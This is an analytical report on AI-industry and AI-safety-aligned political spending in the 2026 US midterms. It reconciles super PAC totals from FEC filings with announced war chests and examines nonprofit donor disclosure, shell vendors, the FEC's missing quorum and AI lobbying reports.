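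Repeated entries are the most likely cause. Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows Jobs and Democracy PAC buying $294,142 of digital advertising four times on 15 June and twice on 17 June. It also lists five digital purchases of $114,285 on 16 June, along with repeated television and newspaper buys. Some of these may be separate purchases at the same price, and others may be a single purchase reported in a first notice and again in a corrected one. Keeping only one of each identical purchase per day would cut the total by $2.1 million, slightly more than the gap, so the repeats could explain all of it. This doesn't show which repeats are errors.

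The committee's total spending gives some support to the higher figure for Bores, $15.03 million. The committee paid out $20.07 million by 30 September. It spent about $3.45 million on all other candidates, even counting ads that ran after that date, which leaves at least $16.6 million for Bores and everything else. Other costs were therefore at least $1.6 million if the higher figure is right, but at least $3.4 million if Bores's share was $13.2 million, which seems high for a committee whose main purpose was to buy ads. This is weak evidence, because other costs could include polling or gifts to other groups. Schedule E of the committee's July quarterly report, in its latest amended version, would show which figure is correct.

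Fortune's higher total also includes groups outside the two networks. By 4 June, Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* had recorded two of them, You Can Push Back with $1.90 million and Dream NYC with $581,549. Dream NYC's largest donor was Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, according to Transformer's *Dream NYC* (2026). Guardrails Alliance joined them in mid-June.

| Committee | Position on Bores | Amount |
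|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For | $15.03 million |
| **The two networks** | | **$23.19 million** |
| You Can Push Back | For | at least $1.99 million |
| Dream NYC | For | at least $0.58 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For | at least $0.29 million |
| **All five committees** | | **about $26.0 million** |

With Citation Needed's figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC, the two-network total would be about $21.4 million. Fortune's number is still $1 million above the five-committee total. Dream NYC may have spent more after 4 June, and a count made that week would have included any duplicate notices that the committees had not yet corrected.

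The total also rose very late. On 4 June, the same Transformer record showed $9.67 million for the whole race, including $3.01 million from Jobs and Democracy PAC. By Transformer's figures, four-fifths of that committee's spending on Bores came in the last 19 days. A careful total published at the start of June would have shown the industry-aligned network outspending its rival in this race, but by primary day its rival had spent more.

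### Both networks at the end of the cycle

The post-general reports, due on 3 December, give these accounts' closing cash balances as of 23 November and their donors from the last weeks of the campaign. The table below uses only earlier filings. Its spending figures extend to a later date than its receipts because the fast notices cover only spending.

| | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network |
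|---|---|---|
| Contributions from outside the super PACs | $75.9 million | $21.6 million to two of the three committees, by 30 September |
| Independent expenditures | $37.6 million, early December | $24 million to $26 million |
| Last reported cash | just over $20 million, early November | $1.1 million in the same two committees, 30 September |

Leading the Future spent $18.7 million through Think Big, $16.3 million through American Mission and $2.5 million through Building the Future, with a small difference from rounding. The totals also depend on the closing date. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, puts the network's general-election spending at $7.4 million by 26 October. Stan, citing WIRED, put it at about $10 million after the vote. The figure for Graham's race alone rose from $4.8 million in Stan's article, two days after the election,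 to $5.2 million in Citation Needed's count a month later.

Public First's receipts need the same subtraction as Leading the Future's. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy PAC had taken in $20.74 million and the Public First super PAC $4.91 million, for a total of $25.65 million. Subtracting the $4.05 million that passed between them leaves $21.6 million. Of that, $16.4 million came from the nonprofit Public First Action. This money belongs in a super PAC total because it first appears in federal election records as super PAC receipts, but it must be subtracted if the total also includes gifts to the nonprofit.

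Those receipts leave out Defending Our Values, the network's Republican committee. It had spent $7.4 million by 22 October, so it must have raised or owed about that much. Excluding the $300,000 it received from Public First, the network's outside money comes to roughly $29 million. Because the Bores count is disputed, the network's spending is either $25.9 million, using Transformer's figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC, or about $24 million if the lower count is right. Neither spending total includes any ads that Defending Our Values ran after 22 October.

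The available figures don't yet account for all of Leading the Future's money. It received $75.9 million in contributions and spent $37.6 million on elections, which should leave about $38 million, but Stan reported just over $20 million left. The Florida gift and running costs up to March explain about $4.4 million of the difference, so around $14 million is unexplained. Stan's figure may be too low, however. Bot Mutiny reports that the whole network had $34 million in October, and subtracting all $10 million of general-election spending from that would still leave $24 million. Even with that higher balance, about $10 million went to something other than reported election ads, most likely later running costs, prepayments to vendors, or gifts to state committees and nonprofits. Schedule B of the October and post-general reports should show which.

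Schedule A of Building the Future's post-general report should list who paid for the group's $2.51 million of ads. The network's outside contributions stay at $75.9 million if the money came from Leading the Future, but rise if it came from a new donor.

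## Comparing announced war chests with reported money

Two similar figures in Bloomberg Government headlines from early 2026 measure different things. *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* appeared in January, and *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* appeared in April. In between, the two investors gave Leading the Future another $25 million. The January figure was what the network's super PACs had received in 2025, and the April figure was what the lead committee had in the bank.

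Stories about political money mix up five kinds of figures. A pledge is money a donor has promised but not yet paid. Money received is what a committee has reported to a regulator as received. Money spent has left the committee's account, and cash on hand is what remained there at the end of the period the report covers. "Raised" is the least reliable of the five, because groups use it for money received, for pledges, and for gifts to nonprofits that never report their donors.

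Money raised is easily confused with money spent when one outlet cites another. CNBC reported in July 2026 that the two largest networks had spent $44 million, by its own count, and had raised more than $200 million, "according to fundraising totals provided by groups". On the same day, The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026) cited CNBC for the claim that spending "runs into the hundreds of millions". The $200 million total also seems to mix dates, adding the $125 million that Leading the Future said it had raised by the end of 2025 to the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised six months later.

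Reporting on safety-aligned money can also blur the difference between money raised and money spent. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had "spent" $48 million on races. That total covers researchers' donations as well as Guardrails Alliance, for which the article gives the amount raised ($11.7 million) but not the amount spent.

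### Leading the Future

| Date | Announced, or reported in the press | In FEC filings |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | $100 million network | $25.1 million received |
| 31 December 2025 | $125 million raised, $70 million in cash | $50.8 million received, $49.6 million in cash |
| Mid-April 2026 | More than $140 million raised | $75.9 million received by 31 March |
| 30 June 2026 | No new total | Still $75.9 million received; more than $24 million spent; $31 million in the lead committee's account |
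| Early November 2026 | Just over $20 million left | $37.6 million spent on election ads, by a count in early December |

When Fortune described a "$100 million super PAC network" in August 2025, the lead committee, Leading the Future, had received about a quarter of that. Its year-end FEC report lists $25 million from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and $100,000 from Perplexity, all dated 22 August. Greg and Anna Brockman's $25 million arrived on 12 September.

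The launch figure can be explained as two pledges of $50 million, each payable in halves. This is a guess from the amounts and dates, but it also fits the later totals well. According to Stan, the network had said that the Brockmans would give $25 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz paid on the same schedule.

In January, the network told NOTUS that its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still had $70 million. The super PACs' filings account for $50.8 million of the money raised and $49.6 million of the cash. About $74 million of the claimed fundraising and $20 million of the claimed cash therefore don't appear in the federal reports. Reporting lag can't explain either gap, because the claim and the filings both run to 31 December.

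Suppose first that all $125 million had arrived. The network would then have spent $55 million by New Year. Because its super PACs had spent only about $1.4 million, its nonprofit side would have had to spend almost $54 million in four and a half months, well above what the super PACs spent on election ads in the whole cycle.

If the $125 million included the $50 million due in 2026, the nonprofit side would have raised about $24 million, kept $20 million and spent $4 million, which is much more believable for a new organisation.

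The April announcement also suggests that the network included pledges in its totals. Axios reported a new total of more than $140 million, about $15 million above January's, but Andreessen and Horowitz had paid in $25 million between the two announcements. If the January total had included only money already received, the April total should have been at least $150 million, so the January total probably included part of their gift.

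One of those promises was for the Brockmans' second $25 million. Leading the Future told the New York Times in February that the money would come in the first quarter, Stan reported, but it never came. If the April total of $140 million still included it, removing it shrinks the gap with the $75.9 million in FEC records from about $64 million to about $39 million.

Most of the rest probably went to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, or consisted of other pledges. In May, the network endorsed 16 Republican state legislators in eight states and supported them with "awareness campaigns" through Build American AI, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker. No public filing gives the cost of those campaigns.

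The lead super PAC can have supplied little of the nonprofit's money in 2025. Its report for that year shows that it could have given at most $500,000, the amount listed as "other disbursements". Such a gift wouldn't help close the gap between announced and reported money, because the super PAC had already reported that $500,000 as received.

The same problem applies to state committees, because the $3 million for American Mission Florida was already in the lead committee's receipts. Only gifts made directly to a state committee could explain why the announced total is higher. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes super PACs on both sides entering state contests, so some direct gifts are plausible. They would have to total tens of millions of dollars to account for much of the difference, and state records would list them.

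Reporting lag doesn't explain the April total either, because the filings covered the period up to about two weeks before the announcement and the July reports showed no large new gifts. Counting transfers twice could account for some of the gap, but no more than $20 million by the end of March. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* seems to have made this mistake when it gave "$95M+" as the total raised, since $75.9 million plus $20 million in transfers comes to $95.9 million.

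The evidence supports both unpaid pledges and money held by a nonprofit as explanations for the gap, but outsiders can't yet determine how much each accounts for. Build American AI's 2025 tax return would help, because it must state the group's total revenue for the year. Revenue of about $24 million would fit the pledge explanation, while $70 million or more would rule it out. If the group keeps calendar-year accounts and took the usual extension, the return was due in November 2026.

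The network's super PACs spent $37.6 million on election ads, less than half the roughly $80 million implied by figures reported after the election. Stan, citing WIRED, reported that the network launched with a war chest of around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, but $25 million of the original sum never arrived.

### Public First

Public First's announced totals come mainly from its nonprofit, Public First Action, so they were never going to match its super PACs' reports.

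| Date | Announced by the group | In FEC filings |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-April 2026 | More than $50 million in cash at the nonprofit | About $2.8 million in cash at the three super PACs on 31 March |
| 30 June 2026 | $80 million raised | About $20 million spent |
| 30 September 2026 | No new total | Roughly $29 million received from outside the super PACs |

In April, Brad Carson told Axios that the nonprofit had $50 million in the bank, whereas the $80 million announced in June was the total raised to date. The $30 million difference doesn't show how much the group raised in between, because the April figure excludes whatever the nonprofit had already spent.

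By early summer, Public First's super PACs seemed to have spent far more than they had received. In their April filings, the two party committees reported receiving about $5.6 million from other Public First entities, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. The same tracker put the network's election spending at $18.9 million by 22 June.

Reporting lag explains this well, because much of the spending came in the last weeks of the Bores race and the donations behind it became public only with the July reports. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported Dario Amodei's gift on 16 July, more than three weeks after Bores lost.

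Public First Action announced $80 million when its super PACs had received much less. The gap exists because the nonprofit collects most of the network's money and passes only part of it on to the super PACs, not because of lag. It also gives to groups outside the network, including $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that opposed Saikat Chakrabarti in a California House race. The public record contains no failed promise like the Brockmans', but Public First Action doesn't publish its donors, so outsiders can't tell whether its total includes pledges.

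About half of the $80 million can be checked. By the end of June, Anthropic had announced a $20 million gift, and the super PACs had spent about $20 million on elections. The two sums shouldn't overlap, because Anthropic barred its gift from election use. Together they come to roughly $40 million in documented money, assuming the super PACs did not owe vendors much of what they spent. The only evidence for the other $40 million is the group's own statement.

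Leading the Future does about equally well on this test, with $75.9 million documented out of more than $140 million, or slightly over half. The quality of the evidence differs, though, because FEC reports name the donors of nearly all of Leading the Future's documented money, while the evidence for half of Public First's is a donor's own announcement. However, at least one of Leading the Future's large promises is known to have failed.

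Counting announced projects can also inflate Public First's total. The $15 million campaign aimed at conservatives, which Baeza Garcia reported in July, was a plan to spend money. Some or all of that money may have come from the $80 million, so a compiler shouldn't add the two figures.

### Meta and Innovation Council Action

Compilers usually list Meta's money as commitments of $45 million to American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million to a California committee, but Meta had already paid the $45 million in 2025. Readers can check the $20 million in California's own records.

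Very little of this money had visibly reached voters by the summer. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* put spending by Meta's groups at $1.9 million by 22 June, about 3 percent of the $65 million. That money paid for ads and mailings by Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. The paper called the two large committees "dormant", which is too strong for the California committee, because the tracker draws on federal, Texas and Illinois filings and would have missed spending reported in California. The $1.9 million is therefore a minimum.

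Innovation Council Action's $100 million was a spending plan, which a group can announce before it has raised the money. Macias's *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) both reported how much the group intended to spend, not how much it had raised.

Transformer searched for the group's spending in June and found none. It did find that an officer of the nonprofit had filed to dissolve it on 29 April, then revoked the filing 11 minutes later. The next day, the same officer filed to close Innovation Council PAC, a committee that appeared to be related. A spokesperson denied that the group's plans had ever been tied to that PAC. The group had also posted a YouTube video, viewed 15 times, that praised American AI companies.

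Innovation Council Action's $100 million should be counted as pledged until a filing or an identifiable campaign supports it. Three weeks after Transformer's article, The Next Web listed the group with Leading the Future among the super PACs through which AI money was "pouring" into the midterms. By then, Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries, while Innovation Council Action, which isn't a super PAC, had no known election spending.

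### Why announce a large total?

A large announced total can influence more politicians than an ad, which affects only one race, because legislators considering an AI bill can't know which opponents the group will attack. Citation Needed lists almost no spending by Leading the Future's super PACs against anyone but Bores. Other potential targets could judge their risk only from the announced total and the spending against him.

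Groups say this fairly openly. When Leading the Future published its January total, its leaders told NOTUS that candidates who "grasp the stakes can expect us to help elevate that message". Taylor Budowich, who runs Innovation Council Action, combined a similar offer with a threat. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* quotes his statement that "the cavalry is coming" to support policymakers who stand with the president and to "hold accountable the ones who don't".

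A group also risks little by announcing a generous figure. Each FEC report carries a warning that the signer may face penalties for false or incomplete information. A press release carries no such warning, and a group can combine pledges, nonprofit money and cash into one total without showing the breakdown. A high total may also attract donors, since people are more willing to fund a campaign that looks winnable, although none of the groups has given that as its reason.

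Announcing a large sum can also help the other side raise money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates open to AI regulation after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that politicians would keep quiet if "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" might target them. Other donors told Curi much the same. Curi also reported that the industry-aligned side had spent less than its opponents expected, so some of the money its opponents raised was a response to expected spending that never happened.

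## Tracing donors and vendors that the filings do not name

Jobs and Democracy PAC's reports to the FEC name an Adobe employee who gave $1,000 and Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and gave $100,000. But the committee's largest contributor, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), is the nonprofit Public First Action, which had given $15.4 million by the end of September. That is about three-quarters of the committee's receipts, and the FEC's records don't show where the nonprofit got the money.

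A donor can stay hidden from the public by giving to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC. Both steps are usually legal. The nonprofit doesn't have to publish its donors, and the super PAC correctly reports the nonprofit as the source of its money.

### When a nonprofit must name its donors

Under federal election law, the answer depends mostly on what the nonprofit does with the money.

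| What the 501(c)(4) does | Donors it must name to the FEC |
|---|---|
| Lobbies or runs ordinary issue ads | None |
| Buys ads urging votes for or against a federal candidate | Those who gave more than $200 to pay for election spending |
| Buys broadcast ads that mention a candidate shortly before an election | Those who gave $1,000 or more for such ads |
| Gives money to a super PAC | None; the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor |
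| Exists mainly to elect or defeat federal candidates | Everyone who gave more than $200, because it must register as a political committee |

Whether a group must name a donor when it buys election ads depends on why the donor gave. Someone who gives to the group's general work can stay anonymous, even if the group later spends the money on an election ad. Until a federal appeals court tightened the rule in 2020, the FEC required groups to name only donors who paid for a particular ad. But a nonprofit can still avoid the rule by giving to a super PAC that buys the ads instead.

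Watchdogs sometimes argue that a nonprofit should have registered as a political committee. Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors* (2026) describes a complaint about Conservatives Network, a 501(c)(4) that started during Missouri's 2022 Republican Senate primary. The group spent over $600,000 on an ad supporting Eric Schmitt, did almost nothing else, and went dormant. Its donors were still unknown when the complaint was filed in January 2026, more than three years after the primary.

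That argument would be much harder to make against Public First Action. The group had raised at least $100 million by late July, counting its June total of $80 million and Anthropic's second gift, and assuming it had already received the full $80 million. About a quarter of that went to super PACs. It would be better to compare the super PAC money with the group's total spending, but the group hasn't published that figure.

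Making a political contribution in someone else's name is also illegal. If a donor gives to a nonprofit on the understanding that the money will go to a particular super PAC, the super PAC should report the original donor. An older complaint in the FEC's files alleges that unknown donors used several nonprofits this way to fund super PACs and hide their names. Proving such a case takes evidence of the understanding, such as an email or a witness. Nobody has published such evidence about Public First Action.

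The annual tax return, Form 990, can arrive a year after the election, and it doesn't name donors either. It gives the nonprofit's total revenue and spending, its political spending, the political organisations it paid, and its highest-paid contractors. A schedule lists gifts of $5,000 or more, but since 2020 the IRS has let 501(c)(4)s leave donors' names off even the copy it receives. The public copy should still give the amounts, so readers could tell whether the money came from a few large donors or hundreds of smaller ones.

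### Public First Action's election money

Axios reported that Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action in the second quarter of 2026. The committee's July report starts on 4 June, so that figure may leave out money received before then. The committee's records show $2.65 million from Public First Action in the first quarter and $12.75 million between April and September, which puts the second-quarter total anywhere from nearly $10 million to $12.75 million.

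Koltai found that the nonprofit also gave $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First, the network's other two super PACs. That brings its total to $24.3 million, more than four-fifths of the money the three super PACs received from outside the group.

Named individuals gave Public First most of the remainder, about $3.9 million, including $3.15 million from Anthropic employees. The two largest gifts were $1 million from Dario Amodei and $999,900 from Peter Lofgren, an Anthropic researcher. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. Citation Needed describes this super PAC as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic", but the FEC's records show gifts from the company's employees, not from the company itself.

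Much less is known about the $24.3 million. If Public First Action has kept to the terms of Anthropic's gifts, none of it came from Anthropic. By its own account, the group had enough other money to cover it, since about $60 million of the $80 million it had announced by 30 June came from donors other than Anthropic. It said $20 million of the total had arrived in the previous ten days. Axios reported that the group's organisers credited a backlash against the industry's election spending, but they didn't name the donors.

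Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticised the arrangement in April, calling it ironic that a group demanding transparency from AI companies was hiding its own donors. By then the nonprofit had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, less than a quarter of what it would pass on by the autumn. Public First Action told Transformer that its policy is not to comment on donors. Cohen said that using a 501(c)(4) in this way "seems pretty standard", and Transformer agreed that it isn't unusual in Washington.

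For federal election money, the safety-aligned network has been less transparent than Leading the Future. Leading the Future's super PACs disclose their donors, including the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the investor Ron Conway, who gave to its party affiliates. Transformer thinks Leading the Future's own nonprofit, Build American AI, almost certainly has undisclosed donors too. But in April, Public First Action was the only AI-related nonprofit of this kind that Transformer found sending money to super PACs.

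### What Anthropic's terms rule out

Anthropic has described the restriction on its donations in two ways. It didn't mention a restriction when it announced the first $20 million on 12 February. In April, a spokesperson told Transformer that the company had "restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections". When Anthropic announced the second $20 million in July, it wrote that the restriction applied to both donations and ruled out spending on "federal, state, or local" candidates' races.

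The July wording is broader because it also covers state and local races. The original terms may have been that broad, with the April statement mentioning only the part Transformer had asked about, or the company may have widened the terms later. The gift agreement would settle this, but neither side has published it.

Anthropic disclosed the restriction only after Transformer asked about the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. The ban covers gifts to super PACs, so a contractor that funds a nonprofit with super PACs has a good legal reason to keep its money out of elections. In January, before Anthropic announced its first gift, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* had raised the possibility that Anthropic would use Public First to get around the ban. It noted that violations through nonprofits are hard to catch and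 penalties are small. The FEC fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 for giving $300,000 to a super PAC in the 2020 election cycle.

The industry-aligned side also has a contractor among its donors. Transformer reports that Perplexity, which has federal contracts, gave its $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate company, Perplex AI. That money went directly to a super PAC, unlike Anthropic's gift.

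The delay in disclosing the restriction probably helped Public First Action. Transformer argued that the belief that Anthropic was paying for election ads made the network look like a serious rival to Leading the Future, may have attracted other donors, and reassured politicians that they would have support if they backed AI regulation.

### Whether restricted gifts free other money

A restricted gift can increase election spending even if none of it goes to elections. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million from ordinary donors and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The nonprofit can spend the company's $20 million on education, add $10 million of its own, and spend its remaining $20 million on elections. It would then meet the company's condition while raising education spending from $20 million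 to $30 million and election spending from $10 million to $20 million.

Tax rules add to the effect. A 501(c)(4) must usually keep election work below half of its spending, so spending more on education raises the amount it may spend on elections. If Public First Action spent only the $60 million it had raised from other donors by June, just under $30 million of that could go to elections. If it also spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, the limit would rise to just under $50 million.

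However, Public First Action doesn't seem to have needed Anthropic's money to make all of its transfers to its super PACs. The transfers totaled $24.3 million, below the $30 million limit that other donors' money would have allowed, provided that money had arrived and the group spent the rest of it on other work.

Anthropic's gifts may have freed other donors' money for elections, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the group's plans from before the first gift. Without the gifts, the group's leaders might have spent more of the other donors' money on education and less on elections. Or they might have run a smaller education programme and spent the same amount on elections, in which case the gifts freed no money for elections.

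In April, Transformer mainly warned of the opposite problem, that the restriction left the network badly outgunned, "less a competitive counterweight than a paper tiger". The three super PACs later spent at least $24 million, so the restriction did not keep the network out of elections.

A compiler can list Anthropic's $40 million as gifts to a safety-aligned nonprofit and the $24.3 million as election money from unnamed donors, with a note that Anthropic's gifts may have freed up anywhere from none to all of the $24.3 million. Moving a specific amount from one line to the other would require guessing what Public First Action would have done without those gifts.

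The group's 2026 tax return may narrow the range a little, because its balance sheet should separate donor-restricted money from the rest. If most of Anthropic's $40 million was still unspent at year-end, it can't have replaced much of the group's other education spending.

### The companies that Leading the Future's super PACs pay

The FEC's records name nearly all the donors to Leading the Future's super PACs, but they reveal little about who made and placed the ads. On 5 May 2026, the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC against Think Big and American Mission, the network's two main ad buyers. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* gives the figures:

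| Super PAC | Company it paid | Amount | Share of its disbursements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Lantern Production Consultants LLC | over $6.4 million | 96.8% |
| American Mission | Summit Ridge Media Group LLC | over $4.1 million | 94.4% |

Both companies started on the same day, a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on ads. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that both are registered in Delaware and list mail centres as their official addresses. The watchdog found no sign of either company outside its registration papers, although each had supposedly provided a wide range of campaign services.

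Federal law requires a committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200, with the date, amount and purpose. It doesn't normally have to report whom those vendors pay. A super PAC that hires an advertising agency, for example, doesn't need to list the agency's camera crew.

The complaint argues that this exemption applies only to real vendors. According to Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), neither company appears to be a genuine commercial vendor that deals with its super PAC at arm's length. If the companies exist only to pass payments on, the super PACs should have reported the firms that did the work.

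The group had made this argument before, against Donald Trump's campaign committees. Its federal lawsuit (Campaign Legal Center, 2022) described an earlier complaint alleging that the committees had hidden hundreds of millions of dollars in payments by sending them through two firms with ties to the campaign. Campaign officials had apparently created and controlled one of the firms, American Made Media Consultants. The FEC had not pursued that complaint, so the theory was still disputed when the group applied it to the AI super PACs.

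The evidence that Lantern and Summit Ridge are not ordinary vendors is fairly strong, since two unrelated new firms would be unlikely to share a start date and each get nearly all of one super PAC's business. The evidence doesn't show who owns them or who ultimately received the money. A network could also set up a production company whose own staff do real work. Campaign Legal Center's article about the case calls it inconceivable that such new companies provided all those services themselves, but an investigator with access to their bank records could check quickly.

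The super PACs have not publicly responded to the substance of the complaint. Any reply they sent to the FEC would be confidential until the agency closed the case. Leading the Future didn't respond when Sledge asked it for comment in October, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of his article. By then, the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, about three times the sum in the complaint.

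The watchdog suggests two motives. Consultants may not want the public to know they work for a campaign against AI regulation, an unpopular cause. And because most political consultants work for only one party, they may not want their usual clients to know they work for a network that supports both. Both explanations are plausible, but the watchdog offers no direct evidence for either.

Hidden vendors matter much less than hidden donors when adding up spending, because the super PACs still report how much they spent, when, and for or against which candidate. Many of the ads are also public, and Koltai used Google's advertising archive to study more than 300 online video campaigns. The filings don't show who got paid, how the money was split between airtime and fees, or whether the same firm was also working for a candidate the super PAC supported. A shared vendor can be a sign of illegal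 coordination, so that last omission could matter for enforcement even though it doesn't change the totals.

Payments by the network's lead committee, Leading the Future, are easier to follow. Koltai reports that the committee had paid out about $52 million by early November, about $12 million more than it had sent to Think Big and American Mission. That $12 million would explain part of the difference between what the network received and what it spent on ads. Schedule B lists the recipients of that money, though some may be nonprofits or shell companies.

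### Why the FEC had not ruled

The FEC has six seats and needs at least four commissioners to open an investigation or penalise anyone. It has had fewer than four since Allen Dickerson resigned on 30 April 2025, according to the FEC Office of the Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025). His resignation left three commissioners. Trey Trainor left in October 2025, and the remaining two were both Democrats.

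The agency's rules let a smaller group of commissioners handle some routine business, but any decision needs votes from more than one party. Since Trainor left, the two remaining commissioners haven't been able to handle even that business.

FEC staff could still process and publish reports, accept new complaints and responses, and continue investigations that the commissioners had already approved. So campaign finance data kept appearing throughout the midterms, and the agency could query Jobs and Democracy PAC's report in July. But staff couldn't open an investigation into Lantern and Summit Ridge, and nobody could get an official opinion on whether the arrangement was legal.

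President Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee approved them on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was expected to vote on the evening of 7 December (Greenwood 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*), and confirmation looked likely because Republicans held 53 seats. Issue One's *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, dated 7 December, describes the quorum as already restored, but the group wrote it before the vote, so it doesn't confirm the result.

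Even with a quorum, the FEC is unlikely to decide quickly. With two commissioners from each party, all four would have to agree before it could act. They would also start with a backlog of more than 300 cases, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. The payments in the AI complaint won't reach that deadline until 2030 or 2031, so the commissioners have a reason to take older cases first. The agency has also lost many experienced staff.

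The FEC has not ruled on whether the complaint is right, so articles about the case should describe the practice as alleged and should not imply that the FEC has cleared the super PACs.

### Clues outside the filings

Investigators can sometimes work out who is behind a group from other records. Lead Left PAC spent over $2.4 million on ads in the 2026 Democratic primaries. It timed its reports to keep its donors hidden until after the primaries, but it left several clues. Media reports suggested that Republicans were funding it to help Democrats they thought would be easier to beat.

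| Clue | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | Lantern and Summit Ridge began on the same day | One lawyer may set up companies for several clients |
| Address | Lead Left PAC used a Staples store with a virtual mailbox, NOTUS reported | Thousands of ordinary businesses use mail centres |
| Treasurer | Lead Left's treasurer set up one of the companies it paid | Professional treasurers serve many unrelated committees |
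| Website code | Lead Left's site contained a reference to WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform | A designer may have reused an old template |
| Matching sums and dates | Public First Action paid its super PACs $5.5 million soon after Anthropic's first gift | Primaries were about to take place |
| Later tax returns | A nonprofit's return lists its grants to other groups | Individuals and companies file no such public list |

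A shared treasurer is weak evidence by itself, because a few specialists handle the accounts of many committees. The evidence is much stronger when the treasurer also created the company that received the committee's money, as Campaign Legal Center says happened at Lead Left.

A group's start date is more useful when it coincides with another event. In an earlier complaint about the nonprofit Big Tent Project Fund, Campaign Legal Center (2021) noted that the group formed the day after Bernie Sanders won the 2020 New Hampshire primary. The timing suggests why someone created the group, but not who paid for it.

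Matching dates can also mislead. Anthropic announced its first gift on 12 February. Citation Needed's list shows Public First Action sending its super PACs $1 million on 17 February, $1.5 million on 23 February and $3 million on 24 February. The network was spending in Texas and North Carolina, which both held primaries on 3 March, so it would have needed money that week anyway. The dates therefore don't show that Anthropic's money went straight through to the super PACs. They fit an ordinary campaign schedule as well as they fit the idea that the gift freed other money.

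Television stations must post records of political ad purchases, which can help identify hidden vendors because they often name the agency that bought the airtime. If the same agency appears in the records for both Think Big and American Mission, it is probably one of the firms behind the two Delaware companies.

Tax returns are the slowest source but can be the most reliable. Any other nonprofit or foundation that gave money to Public First Action should list the grant on its own return. Public First Action's 2026 return should also list the large gifts it received by amount, and Anthropic's should appear as $40 million. Another entry of around $20 million would suggest that a single donor gave most of the money that arrived in the last ten days of June.

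## Estimating how much federal lobbying is about AI

Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Because a lobbying report gives a single total covering all issues, nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that went to AI. Every published figure for "AI lobbying" therefore depends on a rule for deciding how much of each total to count.

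### Who must report, and what

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 sets the rules for reporting federal lobbying. *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) explains those rules and comes from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, whose offices collect the reports.

1. Someone has to qualify as a lobbyist. That means a paid person who contacts covered officials more than once for a client, and who spends at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. Both conditions must hold. In one of the guidance's examples, a lawyer talks to officials but spends only 15 percent of her time on lobbying, while her colleague spends 25 percent and talks to no officials. Neither is a lobbyist, so their firm doesn't have to register, however much the client pays.
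2. The work has to cost enough. A lobbying firm must register for a client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it spends more than $16,000. The Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* gives 1 January 2029 as the date of the next inflation adjustment. Work below these thresholds leaves no record.
3. The firm or organisation registers within 45 days.
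4. It then reports within 20 days of the end of each quarter. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, and a company with in-house lobbyists files one report for itself.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) shows the standard form, which has one line where lobbying firms report income and another where companies report expenses. Filers round amounts of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000, so a firm that earned $5,700 reports $10,000. The rest of the form lists general issue codes, the specific issues and bills, the lobbyists who worked on them, and the chambers and agencies they contacted. A bill number alone isn't enough to identify the issue, because a long bill can cover many subjects.

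The lobbying disclosure form has no field for the client's position, so a report that lists a bill to override state AI laws looks the same whether the company supported or opposed the bill.

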